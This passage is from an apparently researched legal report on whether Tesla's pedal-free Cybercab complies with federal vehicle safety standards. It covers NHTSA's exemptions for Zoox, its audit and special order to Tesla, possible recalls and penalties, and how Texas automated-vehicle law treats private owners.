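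NHTSA concluded that having to meet every safety standard would keep Zoox from selling "or otherwise commercially deploying" a vehicle at least as safe overall as a fully compliant one. Jonathan Morrison, the head of the agency, said in an interview that Zoox's systems "exceed the equivalent performance requirements of a compliant vehicle", according to Claims Journal's *Amazon's Zoox Wins First US Approval for Paid Robotaxis Without Human Controls* (2026).

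This finding concerns the vehicle's equipment far more than how well it drives. Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026) quotes the decision, in which NHTSA said that, because no standard covers the driving itself, it had "no authority to require a higher level of safety performance" from the system when deciding on an exemption. For example, NHTSA could ask whether the vehicle stopped in as short a distance as a car with a brake pedal, but not whether the software would brake for a cyclist.

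NHTSA used the terms of the exemption to address how the vehicles drive. The agency can widen, narrow or withdraw Zoox's authorization as the technology changes. The law firm summary *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*, from Baker Donelson, lists monthly reports on events such as lane departures and traffic citations, notice of major software releases, and a "kill switch" condition that lets NHTSA order every vehicle to stop operating if it identifies an imminent danger. Claims Journal adds that remote operators must be in the United States, and that Zoox must publish maps of where it operates and may not sell any of the vehicles to the public.

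Only one automated vehicle had received a general exemption before. In February 2020 NHTSA allowed Nuro to build up to 5,000 small electric delivery vehicles over two years without mirrors, a conventional windshield or a backup camera. The vehicles traveled at no more than 25 miles per hour and carried no people, so NHTSA did not have to consider how to protect passengers. *Green Lights and Red Flags* (Fischer, 2026) reports that the agency is reviewing a request for another low-speed delivery vehicle, made by Robomart.

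General Motors petitioned NHTSA in 2022 for an exemption for the Origin. The agency had not decided by 2024, when GM abandoned the vehicle and withdrew the petition.

### Could Tesla sell an exempted car to a private buyer?

Section 30113 permits the sale of exempted vehicles to private buyers. It sets the cap by the number of vehicles "to be sold" and allows NHTSA to require written notice of the exemption to the dealer and to the first purchaser "other than for resale", which describes an ordinary customer. Tesla sold its exempted Roadsters to ordinary customers. The ban on selling Zoox vehicles comes from the terms of Zoox's own exemption, and Zoox had no plans to sell any.

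NHTSA would still have to write exemption terms that work for cars the manufacturer doesn't own. Zoox told the agency that because it did not sell its vehicles, they would "remain in our direct control at all times". Tesla could match some of that control, because a Cybercab cannot run without Tesla's software and subscription. It could provide remote assistance, file monthly reports and disable every car if NHTSA ordered it to. Maintenance would be harder to guarantee, since a private owner might ignore a damaged sensor or put off a repair.

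NHTSA has said that the terms it sets may last for a vehicle's whole useful life. Tesla would then need a way to bind later owners too, whether by contract or by refusing to activate the car. If NHTSA suspended the authorization after a crash, private owners would lose the use of cars they had paid for, whereas Zoox would bear that loss itself.

A demonstration exemption is a much poorer fit for retail sales. Section 30114 does not ban sales, and Zoox cited a 1995 letter in which NHTSA said that the section put no limits on its power to exempt. Private ownership also has a precedent, since collectors import rare cars under the words "show, or display", usually on condition that they drive no more than 2,500 miles a year. But a person who buys a Cybercab to get to work is not demonstrating it. NHTSA might approve a small trial in which Tesla lets selected customers use cars and later takes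 them back. An open-ended program of consumer sales would go beyond any reasonable meaning of "demonstration", and would also avoid the cap and the public comments that Congress attached to general exemptions.

### The cap and Tesla's production plans

Musk said in October 2024 that Tesla was aiming to build at least 2 million Cybercabs a year. An exemption would cover 2,500 a year, or one in 800 at that rate.

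Tesla is still far below that rate. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) estimated in September that there were 1,000 Cybercabs, 1,500 fewer than one year's allowance. The "few" private sales that Musk promised for December would also fit easily within it. The cap is therefore an obstacle to Tesla's plans for mass production, but not to its first deliveries.

The robotaxis Tesla keeps and the Cybercabs it sells would probably both count toward the exemption limit of 2,500 vehicles a year. The limit refers to vehicles "to be sold", which, read literally, would let Tesla keep an exempted fleet of any size. But NHTSA limited Zoox to 2,500 vehicles a year even though Zoox sells none.

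Tesla might also seek several exemptions, since the statute applies the limit to each exemption and does not expressly cap a manufacturer's total. But two exemptions for the same car would plainly defeat the purpose of the limit, and NHTSA would have to find that they served the public interest.

In 2017 the House passed the SELF DRIVE Act, which would have raised the cap in stages to 100,000 vehicles a year, but the Senate never voted on it. In January 2026 a House draft bill of the same name proposed a cap of 90,000, less than a twentieth of Musk's target.

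| Cybercabs Tesla wants to sell in a year | Left unsold under a cap of 2,500 | Left unsold under a cap of 90,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 0 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 7,500 | 0 |
| 100,000 | 97,500 | 10,000 |
| 2,000,000 | 1,997,500 | 1,910,000 |

On July 22, 2026, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy asked Congress to "lift restrictive deployment caps" and to create a voluntary pilot program for automated vehicles that would override state laws. Fischer thought lawmakers might add such provisions to the renewal of the surface transportation law, which was due to expire on September 30. The House version, the BUILD America 250 Act, contains a framework for automated vehicles, but it covers commercial vehicles such as trucks and would not help someone buying a Cybercab for personal use. After the Zoox grant, Baker Donelson wrote that efforts in Congress appeared to have stalled. The cap was still 2,500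 on September 4, according to Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026).

### Should Tesla have to apply?

Tesla says it is not seeking an exemption because the Cybercab already complies with the standards and an exemption would limit production, Axios reports. When someone on X asked Lars Moravy in April 2026 whether the 2,500 limit would apply to the Cybercab, he replied only "No", according to Tesla North's *Tesla Found a Way to Mass Produce Its Robotaxi* (2026).

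Only the first reason has legal weight, because Tesla needs no exemption if the Cybercab complies. If it does not, Tesla can ask Congress to raise the cap but has no right to exceed it. DaSilva (2026), in *Tesla Officially Launches Cybercab And Is Immediately Hit With NHTSA Safety Probe*, describes Tesla as insisting that the car "is exempt" from the rules on manual controls. Tesla has no exemption, and its position depends on some of those rules not applying to the Cybercab.

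NHTSA cannot order a manufacturer to apply for an exemption, but it can enforce the standards until an exemption is the only lawful way to sell the car as designed. The December 2024 inspection report had roughly that effect on Zoox. Tesla could also change the design. Tesla's board chair, Robyn Denholm, said in October 2025 that the Cybercab could have a steering wheel and pedals if necessary.

In Tesla's favor, manufacturers normally certify their own vehicles under American law. Stan (2026), in *Zoox asked NHTSA for permission and got it*, observes that Tesla "has not invented a shortcut" and that the dispute is over whether a manufacturer can certify a car without the controls that the standards specify. The exemption process is also slow. NHTSA took eleven months to decide Zoox's application and never decided GM's. Sidley calls the process "resource-intensive", and NHTSA is already rewriting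 all eight of the standards it waived for Zoox. A company that expects the brake rule to disappear may see little point in spending a year seeking an exemption from it.

Rob Grant, a former executive at Cruise and Lyft, told Axios in August that the Zoox decision would help Tesla certify its own car, because NHTSA had put on record that driving performance is not central to meeting the standards. Grant is right about NHTSA's position, but it does little for Tesla, whose problem under the standards is missing equipment. The decision is unhelpful to Tesla on that issue. NHTSA exempted Zoox from part of the brake standard because its vehicle had no brake pedal, which implies that the requirement applies to such vehicles. Tesla can reply that Zoox asked for the exemption to end an investigation and never admitted a violation, so nobody has tested the point in court.

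Leaving Tesla's certification unchallenged would also raise a question of fairness between competitors. Zoox accepted a limit of 2,500 vehicles, a ban on selling them and federal supervision of its service. Tesla would have none of these burdens, although both companies' vehicles lack the same controls, and the next manufacturer would have little reason to apply for an exemption.

The better argument for an exemption is that the applicant has to show its safety case to NHTSA and, in redacted form, to the public. Tesla has given NHTSA its reasons for certifying the Cybercab, but according to *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026), the public version of its answer contains no information. An exemption also lets NHTSA supervise the driving itself, by demanding reports and halting the fleet. Over a certified car, NHTSA has only its ordinary powers to investigate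 crashes and order recalls. The extra powers seem worth having for a car that private owners will keep in their own garages. But Congress designed the exemption for small numbers, and at 2,500 cars a year it can only be a temporary answer for Tesla.

Following Zoox's path would also be expensive for Tesla in the short run. After giving up its claim of compliance, Zoox spent almost a year under a demonstration exemption before it received a general one. The demonstration exemption did not let it collect fares or sell vehicles without NHTSA's authorization. On the same terms, Tesla would have to make its Cybercab rides in Austin free and cancel or postpone the December deliveries.

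## NHTSA's audit of the Cybercab's certification

NHTSA began investigating the Cybercab on September 3, 2026, the day Tesla first charged for rides in it. In audit query AQ26002, the agency is examining how Tesla concluded that a car without pedals or a steering wheel meets every applicable standard. Tesla has since answered the agency's questions and claimed confidentiality for its entire response. No report of a decision had appeared by December 4.

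### From audit query to special order

In its opening notice, NHTSA gave "public information" as the reason for the inquiry, so it was not reacting to a crash or an owner's complaint. It noted that only a small number of the estimated 1,000 Cybercabs had entered service in Austin. Tesla had already told the agency that it had certified the cars and planned to add more in more places.

NHTSA announced the audit on September 4 as an "enforcement action", in a statement that also promoted its plans to rewrite the standards for automated vehicles. Jonathan Morrison said the agency supported such vehicles but had to "ensure that all of our laws are followed".

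NHTSA then issued a special order on September 10. A special order is a legal demand, whereas an audit query is a request (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell*). Peter Simshauser, NHTSA's chief counsel, signed the order and sent it to Tesla's head of litigation and its regulatory counsel. It contained 21 requests and required a responsible Tesla officer to swear that the company had searched its records diligently and that its answers were complete and correct.

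The widely reported maximum penalty of about $139 million is for failing to answer NHTSA's *Special Order Directed to Tesla, Inc* (2026) fully or truthfully. Under the order, Tesla could owe up to $27,874 a day, capped at $139,356,994. At one violation a day, reaching the cap would take nearly 14 years. The order does not specify what Tesla would owe if the car turned out to violate a standard.

NHTSA also warned that falsifying or withholding information could lead to 15 years in prison. That penalty would be hard to apply here because section 30170 of the Safety Act covers only people who intend to mislead the agency about safety defects that have killed or seriously injured someone. Prosecutors would more likely use the general law against false statements to the federal government, which usually carries a maximum of five years.

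### What NHTSA asked

Tesla had to list every standard to which it certified the Cybercab and explain how it decided which ones applied. For each standard, it had to say whether it relied on physical tests, engineering analysis, simulation or something else.

In Request 10, NHTSA told Tesla to list any standard, or part of one, that the regulations apply to passenger cars but that Tesla believes does not apply to the Cybercab. Tesla had to give its full reasons and say whether its certification depends on those reasons or on other facts. It therefore could not answer merely that the car meets all "applicable" standards, since the dispute is largely about which standards apply.

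In Request 9, NHTSA demands any evidence that the car does not comply, including tests that Tesla discarded as invalid. Such evidence could show whether Tesla had reason to know that its certificate was wrong. For example, an engineer's memo warning that the brake rule applied would be important evidence, unless attorney-client privilege protected it.

NHTSA also asked about individual pieces of equipment. Some of the answers are already in Tesla's manuals. The *Cybercab Rider Guide* states that the car has no steering wheel, accelerator pedal or brake pedal, and the *Cybercab 2026+ Emergency Response Guide* states that it has no side mirrors.

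| Request | What NHTSA asked | What Tesla's manuals show |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | Whether the car has the controls, warning lights and indicators in Standard 101 | A central touchscreen, but no answer on the warning lights |
| 12 | How it displays the gear position under Standard 102 | No answer |
| 13 | Whether turning the steering wheel back cancels the turn signal, and whether the signal has a manual control | No steering wheel |
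| 14 to 16 | Whether Tesla treats parts of Standard 111 as inapplicable, and what mirrors the car has | No side mirrors |
| 17 | Whether it has a rearview image that meets Standard 111 | Cameras, but no answer on whether the image complies |
| 19 | How it meets the foot-control rule in Standard 135 | No brake pedal |

The brake question is the most difficult for Tesla, partly because NHTSA included its own answer with the question. Carscoops' *NHTSA Wants Tesla To Explain What Made Cybercab Street Legal* reports that the agency reminded Tesla that a manufacturer cannot certify compliance with the brake rule unless the car has a foot-operated service brake. NHTSA gave Google the same answer in 2016. The agency also asked Tesla how the Cybercab complies without an exemption.

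Tesla also had to describe the fleet, including its SAE automation level, its size, where and within what limits the cars operate, and how Tesla plans to expand it. NHTSA would need those facts to judge how many cars a recall would cover and how quickly that number would grow.

### Tesla's confidential reply

The answers were originally due on September 30. Tesla asked for eight more weeks, until November 25. NHTSA gave it 30 more days, until October 30, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Safety Agency Sets Oct. 30 Deadline for Tesla Cybercab Answers* (2026). Tesla invited private buyers to order the car two weeks after the new deadline and almost two weeks before the one it had requested.

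Tesla did reply, but Rivers found a single sentence in the public file: "The entirety of this file is confidential business information."

Tesla has made the same kind of claim before, in another NHTSA investigation. It requested confidential treatment for its whole response, so the agency had no public version to post, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025).

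Under part 512 of NHTSA's regulations, a manufacturer that requests confidentiality has to justify the request, and the agency's lawyers decide what qualifies. Test data and design drawings may well contain trade secrets. The case for keeping Tesla's list of applicable standards secret seems weaker, since the list is a legal position about public rules. Section 30167 also allows NHTSA to disclose information that would help it carry out the recall provisions.

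Until the agency does so, a person in Austin deciding whether to take delivery of a Cybercab, or anyone trying to predict the audit's outcome, can learn that Tesla certified the car but not why.

### The joystick and the temporary controls

In its opening notice, NHTSA wrote that the cars lack "permanently attached, conventional manual controls". The words "permanently attached" suggest that the agency had temporary controls in mind. A week later it asked whether a person could drive the cars with temporarily attached controls, whether Tesla had relied on such controls in certifying compliance with any standard, and how removing them would be lawful. It also told Tesla to say whether its answers on the turn signals, mirrors and several other items would change if temporary controls were attached.

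This suggests that NHTSA had some reason to think Tesla fitted a steering wheel and pedals for certification and then removed them, but it does not prove that Tesla did so, as Carscoops also points out.

Some Cybercabs had such controls. Teslarati, an outlet that follows Tesla closely, reported in April 2026 that test cars at the factory's crash-test area had carried temporary steering wheels and pedals "to meet current federal regulations". By then an observer had photographed about 14 cars without steering wheels in the factory's outbound lot. Teslarati's report is the best public evidence for the theory, but the explanation is the outlet's own, and test cars may have controls for reasons unrelated to certification.

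Tesla might, for example, have needed a pedal to run the federal braking tests, which specify how hard the driver may press it. Those tests could show that the Cybercab stops in the required distance, but not that the car Tesla later put on the road has a foot control.

A person inside the production car can also drive it with a virtual joystick on the touchscreen. TechSpot described a rider's video that showed the joystick beside a view from the car's cameras. Jalopnik's *Instead Of A Steering Wheel, The Tesla Cybercab Uses An On-Screen Joystick* reported that two riders tried it and neither could move the car. Citing Tesla's manual, Jalopnik said the controls are for emergencies and that first responders must call Tesla and show a badge before they can use them.

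Tesla may have built an earlier Cybercab prototype to work with something like a video game controller, according to a report relayed by Stumpf (2024) in *Tesla's CyberCab Can Be Driven With An Xbox-Like Controller*.

Neither device would satisfy the brake rule, because the rule requires a foot control and the screen and controller are operated by hand. The emergency Stop button on the ceiling would not satisfy it either, and the driving system still does the braking when a passenger presses it. According to Tesla, pressing the button signals the car to pull over immediately, ends the ride and connects the passenger to support staff.

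The touchscreen joystick could even hurt Tesla, because NHTSA's 2022 amendments and its pending brake proposal give relief only to vehicles without "manually operated driving controls". If the joystick counts as one, the Cybercab would not qualify. Tesla could answer that the joystick is not a driving control in that sense, because Tesla keeps it locked and it is meant for emergency workers moving a stranded car at low speed. That seems right as long as the joystick stays locked. The argument would be weaker if the software Tesla is writing to let owners free their own cars gave them the same joystick from inside the car.

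### Whom the make-inoperative ban covers

If Tesla certified the Cybercab with temporary controls, it would have had to remove them before carrying passengers in the cars now on the road. NHTSA cited section 30122(b) of the Safety Act, which forbids certain businesses to "knowingly make inoperative" any part of a device or design element installed to comply with a federal standard. For example, a repair shop violates this section if it disconnects a customer's airbag and returns the car.

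The ban applies to manufacturers, distributors, dealers, rental companies and motor vehicle repair businesses. It exempts a business that reasonably believes nobody will use the vehicle while the equipment is not working, other than for testing or a similar purpose during maintenance or repair. That exemption would not apply to Tesla for cars it was sending out to carry paying passengers.

Temporary controls, such as a removable brake pedal, cannot make the pedal-free Cybercab compliant. If the brake rule requires a foot control, taking the pedal off disables required equipment. Otherwise, taking it off is harmless, but Tesla never needed it for certification.

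Section 30112 requires a new car to comply with federal safety standards when the manufacturer sells it. A Cybercab certified with a pedal but sold without one would have the same problem as a Cybercab that never had a pedal.

The ban in section 30122 does not cover private owners, so an owner could remove a pedal at home without violating it, though a repair shop that did the job for money would violate it. In principle, Tesla could deliver a Cybercab with a working wheel and pedals and leave the owner to detach them. NHTSA would have good reason to call that a sham if Tesla had designed the controls to come off and expected every buyer to remove them. The plan would also not work for Tesla's own robotaxis, because the ban covers Tesla as their manufacturer. There is no sign that Tesla intends to try it, and its rider guide describes a car without a wheel or pedals.

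### Tesla's best available defense

Tesla has not published its reasons for certifying the Cybercab, so any account of its defense is inferred. Lambert expects Tesla to argue that rules written for human drivers were never meant for a car that drives itself. NHTSA appears to expect the same argument, since request 10 describes it in some detail.

Tesla would do better to argue each standard separately than to claim that all rules about drivers do not apply. Its case is strongest on the optional controls and defensible on the mirrors. The touchscreen might satisfy other rules if it shows the required warnings and images, but Tesla would probably lose in court on the brake rule.

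If Tesla lost, it could still argue that it had taken reasonable care. The ban on selling noncompliant cars does not apply to a person who, despite exercising reasonable care, had no reason to know that the vehicle failed a standard. Tesla might show that it tested the brakes thoroughly, took legal advice and adopted a reading that no court had rejected. Zoox defended its own certification in similar terms.

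But NHTSA's answer to Google, its challenge to Zoox and its June proposal on brakes all gave Tesla reason to know that the agency disagreed. Arguing good faith is more likely to reduce a penalty than to avoid one. It would not prevent a recall, because even a careful manufacturer has to remedy a noncompliant car.

Tesla could also fall back on its temporary controls and argue that the brake standard requires a foot control but does not require it to stay attached. This argument is unattractive because, to explain why it fitted the pedal, Tesla would have to accept that the rule might apply to the Cybercab, and then justify removing the pedal.

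### How the audit could end

NHTSA has no statutory deadline for finishing an audit query. The Zoox inquiry lasted 29 months, and if this one took as long, it would end in early 2029. It could end much sooner, because Tesla has already supplied its answers and most of the equipment in dispute is visibly missing.

NHTSA can close the audit without ruling on the certification. The certification would then stand, but the agency would not have approved the car and could open another inquiry later. If NHTSA accepted Tesla's arguments, it might publish an interpretation explaining why, which would be far more useful to Tesla and its competitors than a closing notice alone.

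Tesla could itself decide that the Cybercab doesn't comply. A manufacturer that decides in good faith that its vehicles fail a standard must report to NHTSA within five working days and then notify owners. Most recalls begin with a manufacturer's own decision, sometimes after pressure from the agency.

If Tesla refused, NHTSA would have to proceed under section 30118. It would publish an initial decision and give Tesla and the public a chance to respond. It could then make a final decision and order a recall. If Tesla still refused, the government would have to sue in federal court, where a judge would decide whether the foot-control rule applies to a car that no human drives. NHTSA can order a provisional notice to owners while such a case is pending.

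The government can also ask a court to stop the sale of new cars that violate a standard. That would matter most to people who have paid the $1,000 deposit and are waiting for delivery.

If Tesla had to recall the Cybercab, section 30120 would let it choose among three free remedies: repairing the car, replacing it with an identical or reasonably equivalent one, or refunding the purchase price less a reasonable allowance for depreciation. If Tesla chose repair and didn't fix the car within a reasonable time, it would have to offer a replacement or a refund. If the car isn't adequately repaired within 60 days after the owner brings it in, that is evidence of unreasonable delay.

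Tesla often repairs cars with over-the-air software updates. *Update Vehicle Firmware to Correct Front Parking Lamp Intensity* describes a recall for a violation of Standard 108 that Tesla fixed this way, without a service visit. Tesla might add a missing warning light to the Cybercab's touchscreen in the same way, but it would have to install a foot control by hand. A replacement Cybercab would have the same fault, so Tesla would have to offer a modified car or perhaps another model. A refund might well be the cheapest choice while only a few buyers have cars, though it is unclear whether it would cover the subscription fees they had already paid.

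Tesla could try to avoid a recall by petitioning NHTSA to treat the noncompliance as inconsequential. It would have to file within 30 days of the finding, and NHTSA would publish the petition and take comments before deciding. The usual test is whether the noncompliance exposes people to a significantly greater risk than a compliant vehicle would.

Tesla would have an unusually strong case on the brake pedal, because nobody in the car is supposed to drive it. The case on the mirrors would be harder, since Tesla would have to show that the driving system sees at least as well with its cameras as a person does with mirrors. But a manufacturer files this petition only after a finding of noncompliance, so Tesla could not use it while maintaining that the Cybercab complies.

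Like Zoox, Tesla could still apply for an exemption, which would cover at most 2,500 cars a year. It could settle with NHTSA over any earlier sales at the same time.

**Civil penalties.** Section 30165 sets the same maximum penalties for selling noncompliant cars as for failing to answer the special order, but they apply per car instead of per day. The maximum is $27,874 per car, close to the Cybercab's price of $29,990. One violation for each of the 1,000 cars in the audit would carry a penalty of up to about $27.9 million, and Tesla would reach the $139 million limit at about 5,000 cars.

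These are maximums. The amount depends on factors such as the gravity of the violation, the risk of injury, the company's size and what it did to correct the problem. NHTSA usually negotiates the sum. The money goes to the government, not to owners.

For a private owner, the federal consequences would be milder than the word "illegal" suggests:

| Outcome | Using the car | Selling it second-hand |
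|---|---|---|
| NHTSA closes the audit | No change | No change |
| Recall by repair | Federal law lets the owner keep using it until the repair | Lawful, though a buyer can find the open recall online |
| Recall by replacement or refund | Ends when the owner returns the car | Lawful if the owner keeps the car, but with the recall still open |
| NHTSA finds the noncompliance inconsequential | No change | Lawful, with the noncompliance on the public record |
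| NHTSA exempts cars already sold | Continues on any terms NHTSA sets | The terms may affect the next owner |
| A penalty or a court order against new sales | No direct effect | No direct effect |

The owner has a right to resell the car under section 30112, but few people would pay full price for a driverless car with an open recall over its brake controls, especially if they also needed Tesla's agreement to activate it.

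Tesla could interrupt the owner's use much faster than NHTSA could. The agency regulates manufacturers and has no general power to take a noncompliant car from a private owner. But Tesla might switch off the driving system remotely to limit its liability or as part of a settlement with NHTSA.

NHTSA seems unlikely to order Tesla to fit pedals to existing Cybercabs, because it is preparing a rule under which new ones would not need them. Closing the audit without action would be awkward after the agency required Zoox to seek an exemption. A negotiated result looks more plausible, perhaps a modest penalty and a finding that the missing controls are inconsequential. The timing of the final brake rule may influence that result more than Tesla's reply.

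### The separate petition about school zones

NHTSA is also evaluating a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the posted speed limit in active school zones. The agency received the petition on September 23 and opened its evaluation, defect petition DP26010, on October 9.

The petition covers 2026 Model Y and Cybercab robotaxis with the automated driving system engaged, an estimated 1,000 vehicles. The petitioner supplied links to three videos. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists no crashes, fires, injuries or deaths.

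Anyone may file such a petition, and opening a file on it does not mean NHTSA agrees with it. Section 30162 gives the agency 120 days from filing to grant or deny a petition, so the deadline would be January 21, 2027, if the petition counts as filed on the day NHTSA received it. NHTSA often takes longer. If it grants the petition, it opens an investigation that may or may not find a defect. If it denies the petition, it must publish its reasons.

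A noncompliance is a failure to meet the text of a standard, and NHTSA does not have to show that it puts anyone in danger. A safety defect is a fault in a vehicle's performance, construction, components or materials that creates an unreasonable risk of accidents, injury or death, whether or not a standard covers it. The Cybercab could therefore drive safely and still violate the brake standard. It could also meet every standard and still have a defect, for example if it speeds past schools.

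NHTSA also needs different evidence for the two. It can check compliance with the brake rule by looking at the floor of one car. To establish a defect, it ordinarily has to show a significant number of failures, or at least a real prospect of them, as a federal appeals court held in *United States v. General Motors* (1975), a case about truck wheels that broke. Three videos are weak evidence by that standard. But cars running the same software may repeat the same mistake, so NHTSA could learn a lot from Tesla's speed records and its maps of school zones.

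Regulators have treated this kind of driving error as a defect before. In February 2023, Tesla recalled about 363,000 cars because, among other faults, their Full Self-Driving Beta software could respond inadequately to changes in the speed limit. Tesla fixed the cars with a software update.

A recall over school zones could also end with a free update for a private Cybercab owner, with no visit to a service center. The choice of repair, replacement or refund is the same for a defect as for a noncompliance, and so is the owner's right to resell the car. But a serious enough defect could keep the car parked until Tesla had a fix, because the owner cannot switch off the software and drive the car manually.

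## The Texas automated vehicle statute and the private owner

Texas allows a car to drive itself on public roads with nobody inside, and the car's owner does not need a driver's license. The legislature set these rules in Senate Bill 2205 in 2017 and rewrote them in Senate Bill 2807 in 2025. A company that carries paying passengers in a Cybercab needs the state's authorization. A private owner does not need authorization but is responsible for the car's speeding tickets.

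### What changed between 2017 and 2025

SB 2205 passed with only one vote against it in the two houses combined. It allowed automated vehicles on Texas highways if five conditions were met, and it barred cities and state agencies from adding their own rules. Under the text in LegiScan's *S.B. No. 2205* (2017), the owner "of the automated driving system" counted as the operator, whether or not that person was in the car, but "solely for the purpose of assessing compliance with applicable traffic or motor vehicle laws".

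A car and its driving system can have different owners. A Cybercab buyer would own the cameras and the computer, but Tesla presumably keeps the rights to the software. Under the 2017 wording, a court might therefore have treated the buyer, Tesla, or both as the operator. The Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2017) reports that the bill's author thought the manufacturers of the car and of the driving system would also count as owners. But the enacted text used only the ordinary definition of an owner from the registration chapter.

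SB 2807 removed this uncertainty. Under section 545.454 of the Texas Transportation Code, an automated driving system "is the operator of the vehicle" while engaged, "including" for purposes of traffic law. Because "including" replaced "solely", the system can now count as the operator under other laws, which may matter after a crash. Another 2025 Texas bill would have made the vehicle's owner the operator, but that wording is not in the current statute.

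The act took effect on September 1, 2025, but nobody had to comply with the revised rules until 90 days after two state agencies' regulations took effect. The Texas Department of Motor Vehicles (TxDMV) gives the compliance date as May 28, 2026, in its *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*. The revised rules will therefore apply to every privately owned Cybercab from its first day on the road.

### A speeding ticket for a passenger

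Suppose a private Cybercab drives its owner past a school at 30 miles per hour where the limit is 20. The owner chose the destination but has no pedal to slow the car. The driving system is the operator, so it broke the speed limit. Since software cannot pay a fine, section 545.454(b) directs that the owner receive "any citation" for the violation, even if the car is empty at the time.

If the same car were carrying a paying passenger under Tesla's state authorization, Tesla would receive the citation. TxDMV confirmed this division of responsibility when it adopted its rules for commercial operators, *Chapter 220. Automated Motor Vehicles* (2025). A private buyer thus bears a cost that Tesla covers for its own fleet, although Tesla's software sets the speed in both cases.

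Section 545.454(b) identifies who receives a citation without making that person liable. Speeding is a crime in Texas, punishable only by a fine, and a citation orders its recipient to answer a charge that a prosecutor must prove. The legislature has written owner liability more plainly before. Until 2019, the state's red-light camera law expressly made a vehicle's owner liable for a civil penalty.

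The general offense provisions also favor the owner. Under section 542.301, quoted in Syfert's *General Offense*, a person commits an offense by doing something the traffic laws prohibit, but here the system did the speeding. Section 542.302, quoted in Public.Law's *Offense by Person Owning or Controlling Vehicle*, applies to an owner only if the owner "requires or knowingly permits" the operator to drive unlawfully. An owner who first hears of the speeding from a police officer has a good defense to that charge, but the defense is weaker for one who has watched the car speed past the same school every morning and keeps sending it that way.

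A prosecutor could argue that if section 545.454(b) only determines who receives the citation, nobody will ever be punished when a private car drives itself too fast, and that the legislature surely did not intend citations without consequences. This argument is serious, but section 311.035 of the Texas Government Code requires courts to resolve ambiguities in criminal provisions outside the Penal Code in the defendant's favor, so an owner who fought the ticket would have a fair chance of winning. Most owners would probably just pay, since the fine is generally no more than $200 plus court costs.

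A TxDMV handout for police may also cause confusion. *Law Enforcement Support for Automated Vehicle Authorization Regulation* (2026) describes the operator as whoever "causes the Automated Driving System to engage". By that description, a friend of the owner who starts the ride would be the operator. The statute prevails over the handout, so the ticket should still go to the owner.

When a Cybercab gets stuck and Tesla's staff drive it by remote control, the driving system is presumably not engaged. If so, section 545.454 does not make the system the operator or require the ticket to go to the owner. The traffic code ordinarily defines an operator as a person who drives or has physical control of a vehicle, which arguably covers the remote worker. If that worker backs the car into a fire lane, the owner has a strong case against being ticketed.

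### The six conditions for using the car

Under section 545.455(b), an automated motor vehicle may use Texas roads with its driving system engaged only if it meets six requirements. Five date from 2017, and SB 2807 added the one about a minimal risk condition. If a Cybercab failed to meet any of them while away from home, its owner would have to have it towed.

1. The car must be capable of obeying Texas traffic and vehicle laws. One speeding ticket would not prove that a Cybercab is incapable of this, but repeated speeding in school zones might, at least until Tesla corrected the software.
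2. It must have a recording device installed by the manufacturer of the car or of its driving system. Tesla makes both, so the owner has nothing to add.
3. Its automated driving system must comply with applicable federal law, including federal safety standards. This is the hardest condition to apply because it may or may not cover the rest of the car.
4. It must be able to reach a minimal risk condition if the driving system fails. The statute does not require the car to free itself afterwards.
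5. It must have Texas registration and a Texas title, like any other car kept in the state.
6. It must have liability insurance, or self-insurance, of at least the amount the law requires for its type and use.

Some Texas equipment rules are written for vehicles with human drivers, such as the requirement for a mirror that shows the operator the road behind. Since 2021, section 547.618 has exempted vehicles designed to be operated by an automated driving system on every trip. According to Counsel Stack's *Equipment Required for Certain Automated Motor Vehicles*, the exemption covers equipment that supports a human driver and is "not relevant for an automated driving system".

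A Cybercab therefore does not need the mirror under Texas law. It still needs headlamps, brake lamps and turn signals, because other road users rely on them, and it needs working brakes because the automated driving system uses them. The exemption does not change the federal mirror standard. Texas stopped requiring safety inspections for most noncommercial vehicles in January 2025, so no state inspector will check the equipment before a private owner registers the car.

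The recording device could help an owner who disputes a ticket. The House Research Organization's 2017 analysis for state legislators, *SB 2205*, explained that such a device may record speed, location, steering or braking. The CMS law firm guide *Autonomous vehicles law and regulation in Texas, United States* lists four ways for others to retrieve the data: by court order, with the owner's consent, for safety research that keeps the owner anonymous, or to determine whether a crash requires emergency services. So police seeking the car's speed record for an ordinary ticket would need the owner's consent or a court order.

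A private owner must carry the same minimum insurance as any other Texas driver: $30,000 for one person's injuries, $60,000 for all injuries in a crash and $25,000 for property damage. The House Research Organization reported that some opponents of the 2017 bill wanted higher limits because small companies that retrofitted cars with driving systems might be unable to pay for the harm they caused. Supporters replied that an automated car could do no more damage than a human driver. The legislature kept the ordinary minimum. Tesla requires owners to find their own insurance, and Muller reports that it is unclear which insurers will cover a privately owned car that drives itself.

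### Must the whole car meet federal standards?

The federal condition requires "an automated driving system in compliance with applicable federal law," including the safety standards. NHTSA is examining whether the Cybercab violates those standards by leaving out equipment such as a brake pedal. If Texas requires only the driving system to comply, the missing pedal may not matter to the owner. If it requires the whole car to comply, a Cybercab that violates the federal brake standard cannot legally operate on Texas streets.

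The grammar suggests that the condition applies only to the driving system. The compliance phrase directly follows the words "automated driving system", whereas the registration and insurance conditions apply to the vehicle. The legislature could as easily have required the vehicle to comply with federal law. On this reading, the condition would not cover a brake pedal, which is not part of the hardware and software that drive a Cybercab.

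But the federal standards regulate vehicles and their equipment, not driving. If the Texas condition covered only the system, its mention of the safety standards would have almost no effect, and courts try to avoid readings that make words in a statute meaningless. The House Research Organization also summarized the 2017 version as requiring the vehicle itself to comply with federal standards, and reported that even the bill's supporters said autonomous cars would still have to meet all of them.

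In 2025, the legislature changed this condition from compliance with federal law "and" the safety standards to compliance with federal law, "including" those standards (Senate Research Center, *Bill Analysis*, 2025). This slightly favors the narrower reading, because the standards are now one example of the federal law that the driving system must satisfy. The legislature might have expected federal standards for driving systems to come later. The analysis does not explain the change, and its statement of the bill's purpose covers only trucking companies and their contractors.

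A court could also take a middle position and read the condition to mean that a manufacturer must not break a federal standard when fitting the driving system. The missing pedal would then count against the Cybercab, because Tesla left it out to let the system do the braking, but a faulty seat belt would not, since it has nothing to do with the automation.

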